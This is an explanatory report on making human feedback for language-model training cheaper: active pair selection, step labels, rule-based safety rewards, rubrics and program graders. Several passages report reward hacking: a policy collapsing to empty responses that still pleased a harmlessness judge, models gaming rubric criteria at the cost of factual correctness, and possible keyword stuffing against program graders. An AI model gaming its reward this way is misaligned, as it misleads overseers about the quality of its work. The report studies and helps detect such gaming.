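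Collecting all the comparisons at the start did clearer damage and led to the endless volleys of Pong. Whether to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes is therefore a separate question from whether to select pairs cleverly. Later papers often report the gains from both as a single number.

### Sixteen responses and a hundred reward heads

The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts with one comparison for each. Their method handles 64 prompts at a time:

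1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model scores every response 100 times. The 100 scores come from 100 small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head adds a fixed random network to a trainable one, so the heads start out different and their predictions converge only where the data push them together. All this adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.
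3. Each head's scores give a probability that a person would pick one response over the other. For each prompt, the method picks the pair whose probability varies most across the heads.
4. The judge compares the 64 selected pairs.
5. The reward model trains on the answers, the policy trains against the updated reward model, and the next 64 prompts follow.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and we would learn little from a choice between them. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

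In the fifth step, the policy's update depends on p, the predicted probability that a response beats its rival. The basic signal is p − ½. If p is 0.7, the better response gets a signal of +0.2, which makes it more likely, and the worse one gets −0.2, which makes it less likely. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods of this kind improve for a while and then collapse. Their remedy, the *affirmative nudge*, adds a small positive constant to every signal. With a constant of 0.05 (an invented value, since the paper doesn't give one), the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. The paper shows that the nudge prevents the collapse but doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that making a response less likely moves its probability to other text that nobody has checked, so pushing up slightly harder than down is safer.

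With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000, as measured by win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

The study compared four versions of RLHF:

| Version | Policy that writes the responses | Choice of pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | The starting policy throughout | Random |
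| Periodic | A new policy after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 comparisons | Two of the 16 responses at random |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every 64 comparisons | The pair with the highest variance |

The tenfold gain is the difference between the first row and the last, so it includes both frequent updating and selection, and a planner can't attribute all of it to selection. Only the comparison between the last two rows isolates selection. The paper plots all four curves and concludes that updating and selection each bring enormous gains, but it doesn't state how many comparisons the online version needs to match offline training. According to the paper, earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

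Frequent updating is feasible with human judges. At seven minutes per comparison, ten people finish a batch of 64 in about 45 minutes. Expensive hardware sits idle while they read, so a developer would probably use larger batches.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million comparisons with their method would match one billion with offline RLHF. They fitted the same kind of curve to both methods:

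w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^−b

Here w is the win rate after n comparisons, a is the number of comparisons at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ is the value of b for the new method and b₂ is the value for offline RLHF. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂.

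The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. If the ratio were 1.8 and the gain at 20,000 stayed at 10, the gain at a million would be about 230. With a ratio of 1.5, it would be about 70. The offline curve also has to remain accurate out to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts. The formula assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison, so the projection fails if either levels off first.

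In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback stood in for human judges. The experiment converted this model's scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and drew each choice at random from those probabilities. The simulated judge therefore has consistent preferences, and its errors follow exactly the formula assumed by the reward model being trained, whereas people differ in taste and make mistakes even on easy cases. (Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference.) The same simulated judge scored the final win rates, so the result shows that the method learns this judge's preferences quickly.

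The tenfold gain is a measured result in simulation, and the thousandfold gain is an extrapolation that no budget should rely on.

### A result in favour of random pairs

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported almost no benefit from active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four open models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), so there was no separate reward model. Each run drew on 10,000 examples about harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions.

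The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then selects, from those prompts, the response pairs with the largest *reward margin*, the difference between the scores DPO implicitly assigns to the two responses. The control group used random pairs from the same policy.

AI models supplied all the labels. The authors deliberately included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family), a safety-specific one (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Besides the win rate against the starting model, they measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect policies that please the judge while losing general ability. Some of the results, averaged over three runs each:

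| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate: random | Win rate: selected | Benchmarks: random | Benchmarks: selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
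| General instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with the GPT-5 judges.

The fourth row provides the evidence for selection. Training Gemma-2B on random pairs sometimes ruined the model. In one run, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had passed 70%, presumably because an empty response is never harmful. Selection avoided this, and the authors suggest that it may stabilize fragile models.

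The full results only weakly support that. Average benchmark scores fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. One of those three is the last row of the table, where only selection failed. With three runs per combination, the difference could easily be luck. Checking response length every hundred steps would have caught the Gemma collapse with almost no extra work.

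Oh and colleagues also found that one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, 20.2 times as long as with random pairs (9 seconds). This delay is a serious objection when the labels come from a cheap model, but much less so when they come from people. If an H200 costs $4 an hour (an assumed price), the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. Even if every comparison needed its own cycle, selection would recover that cost by saving one $2 comparison in ten.

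### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Asghari and colleagues get their factor of ten by comparing against offline training. The random pairs in the Oh study came from the current policy, so that baseline already benefited from continual updating. A method could therefore show a tenfold gain over offline training and only a small gain over random online pairs.

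The selection rules are also close to opposites. A large reward margin means the model already predicts a clear winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a training update is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability of the person's choice. If the margin is 3, the predicted probability of the expected choice is 95%, so that choice scales the update by only 0.05. The comparison changes the model much only if the person chooses the other output.

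Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, tested an earlier method with a similar margin rule. On Llama-2, it did well in the first round but worse than random selection overall. They suggest that the model's scores are often wrong at first, so choosing pairs with large margins finds confident mistakes, but that once the scores improve, the rule mostly selects pairs the model already gets right.

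For every candidate pair, their own method computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that pair would move the model's parameters, and picks pairs whose directions earlier comparisons haven't covered. In each round it chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. On summaries and long answers, with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, it reached higher average rewards than random selection. A reward model again stood in for people, both to judge the pairs and to score the trained models' outputs. The authors add that selection methods tend to perform alike on noisy data and on larger models, so the choice of method may matter less when training a large model on human answers.

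Picking pairs with a large predicted difference in quality can still make sense for training a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this on the theory that a policy learns from the contrast between a good response and a bad one. Variance is a better guide when the goal is to correct a reward model.

The lack of a reward model may also matter. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly, without one, and couldn't get competitive results. Without a set of reward heads, Oh and colleagues also had no direct measure of what the model didn't know. The unpredictability of its responses is a poor substitute, because a request for a poem has many good answers and the policy may vary its responses without being unsure of any of them. The Oh study was also smaller. It used models of up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples, while Asghari and colleagues used 9 billion parameters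 and 200,000 prompts. Oh and colleagues leave open what happens at 70 billion parameters and above.

Evidence from both settings and the 2017 tests supports continuing to collect comparisons from the current policy. There is little reason to choose comparisons with the largest margins for human labeling. Choosing by variance across many reward heads looks promising, but the evidence at scale comes from one laboratory that used a simulated judge.

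### Ranking a fixed list

Selection is on firmer ground when the developer only wants to rank a fixed set of items, such as 100 candidate answers. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items in rounds so as to maximise

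p(1 − p)

where p is the current estimate of the chance that the first item wins. The product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time.

In a simulation of 100 items with hidden true values and noisy answers, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model took more than 17,500 to beat it. A method based on quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, did much worse, probably because one wrong answer early in a sort can misplace many items.

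Their experiment didn't train a language model, and the p(1 − p) rule has a weakness when used for that. If two responses are equally good, p stays near 50% however often people compare them, so the rule keeps selecting the same pair. This is tolerable in a tournament, where the order of near-equal entrants is the last thing to be settled. But a reward model has to learn to judge responses to prompts it has never seen, and repeated comparisons of one evenly matched pair won't help with that.

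### What theory guarantees

Theorists have worked out how many queries some of these methods need in simplified settings. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. They prove that a method based on randomised exploration finds a policy within ε of the best possible reward after roughly

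κd³/ε²

comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the acceptable shortfall ε quadruples the number, and doubling the features multiplies it by eight. The factor κ grows with the largest possible gap between two scores. It is about 22 for a gap of 3 and 405 for a gap of 6, because when one response nearly always wins, the answers contain little information about how much better it is.

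The formula is useless as a forecast because it is a guarantee for the hardest case the assumptions allow, and real problems are much easier. With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter model, d³ alone is about 69 billion.

The same paper gives a batch method that collects many candidate pairs, then greedily picks those that add most to what the earlier comparisons cover. If most comparisons have set a long answer against a short one, the weight on length is already well measured, and the next batch should contain pairs that differ in something else, such as tone. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so many people can answer at once. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the batch method needed far fewer queries than asking about every pair.

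Such savings are not guaranteed in general, however. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the total shortfall is to grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under the linear model, typical errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons whether pairs are random or selected, so selection improves only the constant. The thousandfold projection depends on a faster rate. This is possible, since offline training can be slower than the textbook rate if the starting policy rarely produces the responses that matter, but the theory gives no reason to expect it in general.

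Poorly chosen exploration can also waste many comparisons. A common approach is optimism, which means trying responses whose value is uncertain but could be high. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can fail with only three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The method it analyses samples the two bad responses more because how they compare with the good one is uncertain. But both responses in each comparison come from the same policy, so the method ends up comparing the bad responses with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best for about exp(r/τ)/2 rounds, where r is the maximum reward and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. For r = 1 and τ = 0.1, that is about 11,000 comparisons, over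 half of the 20,000.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this avoids the exponential waste, but only in a model with a single prompt and a fixed list of responses.

Newer guarantees are meant to reflect how hard the particular problem is. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for responses unlike those in earlier comparisons, and their bound tightens when the data cover the features well. They assume a linear reward, Bradley-Terry choices and a finite set of candidate reward functions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) likewise replaces a worst-case count of labels with one that depends on the problem. These results help compare methods, but a planner can't calculate a budget from them because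 nobody knows the relevant constants for a real assistant.

### Under 500 labels instead of 100,000

The largest reduction in human labelling with real people comes from Google's advertising business. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes training models to recognise ads that break policy, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large pool of ads. The system groups the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled benign into clusters, finds where the two kinds overlap, and selects pairs of very similar ads with different labels from those areas. Experts judge the selected ads. Some of their labels train the model, the rest test it, and the process repeats until the scores stop improving.

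The baseline models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, and the new ones on roughly 250 to 450 expert labels. Krause and Chang measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Model and task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
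| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Even the smaller model did as well on a few hundred labels as on 100,000. But selection was only one of two changes. The experts agreed with each other at about 0.8, while the crowd agreed with the experts at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. There was no control group of randomly chosen ads with expert labels, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better labels. Krause and Chang themselves observe that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd data reliably. The test ads also came from the same selection process as the new training ads, which probably favoured the new models. (The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no detailed results.)

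This approach suits narrow classification tasks such as detecting clickbait. The model only has to learn the boundary between two answers, so labels far from that boundary teach it almost nothing. Clickbait is also rare, at less than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic, so 450 random ads would contain four or five examples at most. The selected set was about 40% clickbait, or about 180 ads. A pretrained language model can also already recognize clickbait fairly well, so the experts only need to correct it on disputed cases.

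A general assistant has no single boundary. Poems and recipes, for example, are good for largely different reasons, and 450 comparisons can't cover all such differences. That many may still be enough for narrower parts of an assistant's job, such as deciding whether a request is for medical advice.

### Spending the 20,000 comparisons

The developer of the everyday assistant can start with a rehearsal that uses no human labels. A public reward model plays the judge, and the developer runs the whole loop twice, once with random pairs and once with the pairs of highest variance. If selection doesn't help with a perfectly consistent judge, it is unlikely to help with people. If it does, a trial with people is worth running:

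| Use | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Random pairs held out for testing | 2,000 |
| Random pairs for the first reward model | 4,000 |
| Trial group with selected pairs | 3,000 |
| Control group with random pairs | 3,000 |
| Second opinions on 200 pairs from each group | 400 |
| Direct comparison of the two resulting policies | 1,000 |
| Remainder, using the better method | 6,600 |

Both groups start from the same reward model and policy, and each runs for six rounds of 500 comparisons. After each round, the developer updates each group's models on that group's comparisons. Both groups must follow the same update schedule, or the trial will confound the effects of selection and updating, as the tenfold figure does. Each prompt gets 16 responses in both groups, and the developer picks the control group's pair from them at random. Annotators see pairs from both groups in mixed order, without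 knowing which group a pair comes from. Ten annotators need about a day and a half to finish the 1,000 comparisons in each round.

At the end, people compare the two policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. The standard error of the win rate is 1.6 percentage points, so a win rate above about 53% for the selected group's policy probably reflects a real difference.

The trial can detect a large gain from selection but would probably miss a small one. By the rule of one point of accuracy per doubling, a tenfold gain would put the selected group's reward model 2.3 points ahead, while a twofold gain would put it only half a point ahead. Missing a twofold gain would do little harm, because using random pairs for the remaining 6,600 comparisons would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. The final reward model trains on the labels from both groups, so the control group's labels still contribute.

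The developer should also record how long each comparison takes. Pairs on which a hundred reward heads disagree may take people longer to judge, and a method that saves 20% of the comparisons but makes each one 30% slower increases the total labor cost. If the second opinions agree with the first on 70% of the random pairs but only 52% of the selected ones, the method is mostly choosing pairs that people can't judge reliably.

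Even if selecting pairs works better than drawing them at random, it makes sense to keep about a tenth of the remaining pairs random. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one model on two datasets and trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. Labels chosen to fix one model's weaknesses may therefore be less useful for its successor, whereas labels on random pairs don't have that bias.

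The tax assistant's developer can afford only about 2,900 comparisons from accountants. That is too few for this trial, because the final test alone would use a third of them. Random pairs with regular updates are a sensible default, after the same rehearsal with a reward model. Google's method could help with the narrow parts of the job, such as checking whether an answer applies a deduction to someone who doesn't qualify. Having two accountants check each of 450 disputed answers, at $14 per check, would cost $12,600 and leave enough money for about 1,950 comparisons.

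## Choosing between comparisons, step labels, rubrics and rules

An accountant comparing two tax answers may notice that one of them applies a deduction to someone who doesn't qualify. The comparison records only that the accountant preferred the other answer. The developer could instead ask the accountant which step went wrong, and the reply would be a *step label*. Or the accountant could write down a criterion, such as "checks the income limit before applying the deduction", which a language model can apply to any number of answers. A list of such criteria is a *rubric*. *Rules* are similar, but they describe behaviour that should hold across many prompts, such as refusing without lecturing the user.

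| Form | What a person does for one item | Information per item | Reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Reads two whole responses | At most 1 bit | Indirect, through a reward model |
| Step labels | Reads one solution up to its first mistake | At most 3.5 bits for ten steps | Indirect, through a reward model that scores steps |
| Rubric for one prompt | Works out what a good answer needs and writes it down | Several sentences | Every response to that prompt |
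| Rules or a rubric for a whole task | Writes the criteria and grades some examples to test them | Several sentences | Every response to every prompt of that kind |

A step label usually gives the position of the first wrong step, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes. A solution with T steps has T + 1 possible labels, since it may contain no mistake. A ten-step solution therefore has 11 possible labels, so its label can carry up to about 3.5 bits (log₂ 11). Labellers stop at the first mistake because it is often unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a wrong one.

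Written criteria can contain far more information. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so a 100-letter criterion carries around 100 bits. This comparison is loose, because the words only help if the grading model interprets them as the author did.

### Step labels in 2023

The best-known collection of human step labels is OpenAI's PRM800K. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They then trained a reward model based on GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and scored each solution by multiplying those probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 97% each scores 74%, but if one of those steps drops to 20%, the score falls to 15%.

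The alternative was *outcome supervision*, in which a reward model is trained only on whether a whole solution is right. Lightman and colleagues tested both reward models by having them pick the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, and the outcome model did so for 63.8%. A majority vote among the 100 solutions was correct for 61.3%.

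The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the type of label may not have been the only cause of the difference in results. The outcome model had about ten times as much data, but a computer had labelled it by checking only final answers, which gave full credit to wrong reasoning that reached the right answer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using their large reward model instead of people to supply the labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The researchers think this is because marking a whole solution wrong doesn't show where the mistake is, so the model has to infer it.

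The study's figure for active learning came from the same stand-in for people. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem, and the researchers mostly chose *convincing wrong answers*, which had a high score but a wrong final answer. Judging by the slopes of the learning curves, labelling one of these was as useful as labelling about 2.6 random solutions. Human labellers also saw mostly convincing wrong answers, but a control group of human labels would have cost too much, so nobody has measured the 2.6-fold gain with people.

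This kind of selection requires knowing in advance which solutions are wrong. A person who labels them "wrong" therefore adds no information, but one who identifies which of ten steps contains the mistake adds up to 3.3 bits.

A planner should also allow for discarded and incorrect labels. The project collected 1,085,590 labels and trained on about three quarters of them, after discarding quality checks and unfinished tasks. To be admitted, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening test. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers from this that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong, but the true share is probably lower because 75% was the minimum score.

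Reading time is a better unit for a budget here than the number of judgments, which is misleading. PRM800K has about 11 marks per solution, so 20,000 marks would cover only about 1,900 solutions. But if marking a solution takes a person seven minutes, the same as comparing two long answers, $40,000 buys about 20,000 solutions and over 200,000 marks.

### Step labels without people

Researchers in mathematics now mostly get step labels from models. The common method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it K times and checks how often it arrives at the known right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two ways to turn the result into a label:

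soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if any completion reaches it, otherwise 0

If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Both formulas can mislabel a step, because a completion may recover from a bad step or go wrong after a good one. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the errors to the limits of the model that writes the completions. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only one time in ten. The chance that all eight completions fail is then 0.9⁸, or 43%, and in that case both formulas label the correct step 0. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that reward models trained on such labels usually do worse than those trained on labels from people or from an AI judge.

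Generating eight completions per step also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) skips them and instead measures how far each step shifts a model's predictions towards the right answer and away from a wrong one. This cut time and computation by more than 80%.

Newer verifiers also need fewer labels. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. With as few as 8,000 step labels, 1% of the number in PRM800K, it beat older-style verifiers trained on orders of magnitude more. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that 100,000 examples from a more varied set of problems produced a better verifier than 369,000 examples from PRM800K. It concludes that variety matters more than the number of labels, but an AI model labelled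 the more varied set, so the source of the labels may explain part of the difference.

Human step labels are therefore hard to justify where a computer can check the final answer. The completion method needs that check, so without it a person or an AI judge has to read the steps.

### Rules for refusals

In 2024, OpenAI researchers used written rules to teach a chatbot when to refuse a request and in what tone. The method of Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, has four steps:

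1. Researchers break the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and decide which combinations are ideal, tolerable or unacceptable for each type of request.
2. They mark these statements by hand on 518 sample responses and adjust the prompts of a grader model until its answers match theirs.
3. During training, the grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of a new response.
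4. The training program adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary reward model's score:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Nobody has to label anything to set the weights. A language model writes good and bad responses to order, the rules imply their ranking, and a short calculation finds weights that reproduce it. (Constitutional AI, an earlier method, gave its AI judge much broader principles.)

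The baseline used human ratings. Annotators rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7, which comes to about 23,000 ratings for the 5,871 training prompts. Researchers then judged the trained models without knowing which was which:

| Safety training | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
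| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it gives unsafe answers and needless refusals equal weight. A developer who is mainly worried about unsafe answers would choose the human ratings.

When Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 responses, the number the rules needed, a smaller model's F1 score on automated tests was 81.5%, compared with 94.1% with rules. This comparison is only rough because the annotators were different people.

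The figure of 518 also understates how many human judgments the method needs. Each type of response had between 13 and 18 statements, so the researchers made about 7,600 judgments if they marked them all, though they had to read only 518 responses. The method added its rules to a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness. The human safety ratings that the rules replaced made up about 1% of the reward model's data.

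But rules are quicker to repair. The first model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the test set. Mu and colleagues found that the data for safe requests contained too few examples of bad refusals, so they had to fix the dataset and train again. A corrected grading prompt applies to every later response. But they expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

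### Rubrics for expert answers

A rubric usually gives each criterion a weight, and the score is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a tax question has three criteria. The answer should say that the taxpayer doesn't qualify for the deduction (weight 1.0), give the income limit (0.7) and mention the right form (0.3). An answer that gives the limit and the form but gets the eligibility wrong scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 50%.

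Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested where the criteria should come from. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians had written a rubric per prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. An AI judge scored the responses during training:

| What the judge had to go on | HealthBench score |
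| --- | --- |
| The prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be noise, so an expert may not need to write the rubric. If they supply a good answer, a language model can extract the criteria from it.

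Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list of criteria for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise". It did worse because it missed what each question required. In their main experiments, each prompt had its own 7 to 20 criteria, which could grade any number of responses to that prompt but none to other prompts, so the human work still grows with the number of prompts.

A narrow task can avoid that cost. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria (keeping the meaning, keeping names and numbers, being specific and being well formed) and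 used them to grade rewrites of all 79,000 training questions. With eight rewrites per question, that is 632,000 graded rewrites, about 6,300 for each one an expert graded.

Without rewriting, 71.9% of test questions had an answer among the top three search results. Training with a success-or-failure reward lowered that share to 68.0%, and training with the rubric plus a graded measure of search success raised it to 74.0%. Training with the graded measure alone left it at 71.9%, so the rubric seems to account for the gain.

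The simple reward failed partly because the training algorithm learns by comparing the eight rewrites in a group, so it learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. Only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward under the simple reward, compared with about 44% under the rubric. The experiment is a limited model for finance because it used general-knowledge questions with known answers and one training run per setting.

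### Programs that replace the AI judge

Scoring responses with a rubric normally requires a language model to read each one. *ExecRubrics* (2026) showed that a model can instead translate the criteria into code once, and that the code recovers much of people's preferences. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (November 2026), Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues applied the idea to search results and measured what a few human labels add.

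For each search topic, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three short programs that grade passages. For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, a program checks whether a passage mentions the organisation, whether it gives a founding date and whether it is mainly about that. A fixed formula converts the results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and grading with them then costs practically nothing, so they become cheaper than an AI judge at around 200 to 350 documents per topic.

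The researchers measured agreement with trained human assessors by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On three collections, showing the program writer some of the assessors' labels had this effect:

| Collection | No labels | Gain from 4 labels | Gain from 16 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.613 | 0.081 | 0.143 |
| 2020 | 0.483 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| 2021 | 0.653 | 0.054 | 0.096 |

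More than half of the gain came from the first four labels. A likely reason is that the guidelines don't specify where one grade ends and the next begins, and one example of each grade clarifies most of those boundaries.

The researchers picked those examples using grades they already had, so a developer starting without grades can't select one passage of each grade. When the researchers instead used the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest, agreement changed by at most 0.031, which may not be a real change. A developer could have an AI judge assign provisional grades first, then send people a few passages from each grade, but the study didn't test this.

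The labels would probably also cost more than the programs. Sixteen labels would cost about $4.30 per topic, at one minute per passage and $16 an hour including fees. Four labels would cost about $1.10, which makes stopping early attractive.

The programs rely mostly on matching words. For a query about cold bridging in buildings, a human assessor gave a 2 to a passage explaining that heat and cold cross a wall wherever there is no insulation. The programs gave the passage a 0 because it never used the expected phrase. Nobody has yet trained a model against such programs, and a model trained this way might just learn to insert the keywords.

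### The price of reuse

If a rubric grades 600,000 outputs, anything its author forgot to include goes unchecked in all of them. Training makes this worse, because the policy gets better at meeting the criteria as written.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions using rubrics and a fairly reliable AI grader. Three leading AI models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

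The rubrics' criteria may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

Cheap graders add errors. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the share of medical criteria that it newly credited but all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In many of these cases, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

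*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also finds fault with the weighted sum. In its experiments, training on medical rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. The model's score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since cutting the answers by 42% didn't help.

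Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missed diagnosis by meeting easy extra criteria, just as the tax answer scored 50% despite getting the eligibility wrong. The proposed remedy groups criteria that belong together and gives credit only if all of them are met. If the first two tax criteria form a group, the same answer scores 0.3/2.0, or 15%. For each group, the full method also names a fault that cancels the group's credit. This method raised the rubric score to 35.0 and brought the physicians' score back up to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

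The damage varies by subject. In the same study, AI judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's creative and general writing. In science, one judge preferred the trained model and another preferred the untrained one.

A developer can check a rubric for this weakness before training, and a rubric that has it isn't ready to train on. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

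Other remedies work during training. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs faulty rubrics before training, describes *Rubric Dropout* as leaving out some criteria at random at every step, so the policy isn't trained against a fixed list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also has a stronger AI judge regrade responses every 20 steps and treats a growing gap between the two judges' grades as a sign of gaming. This catches grading errors, but if both judges use the same rubric, neither will detect what it leaves out, so someone has to compare some answers without the rubric.

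### Matching the form to the task

| Task | Form to try first | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday answers, tone and style | Comparisons | The reward model picks up habits such as favouring length |
| Mathematics and other work with a checkable answer | Automatic step labels | The completing model fails on hard problems |
| Long calculations that no computer can check | Human step labels | Reading time and labellers' mistakes |
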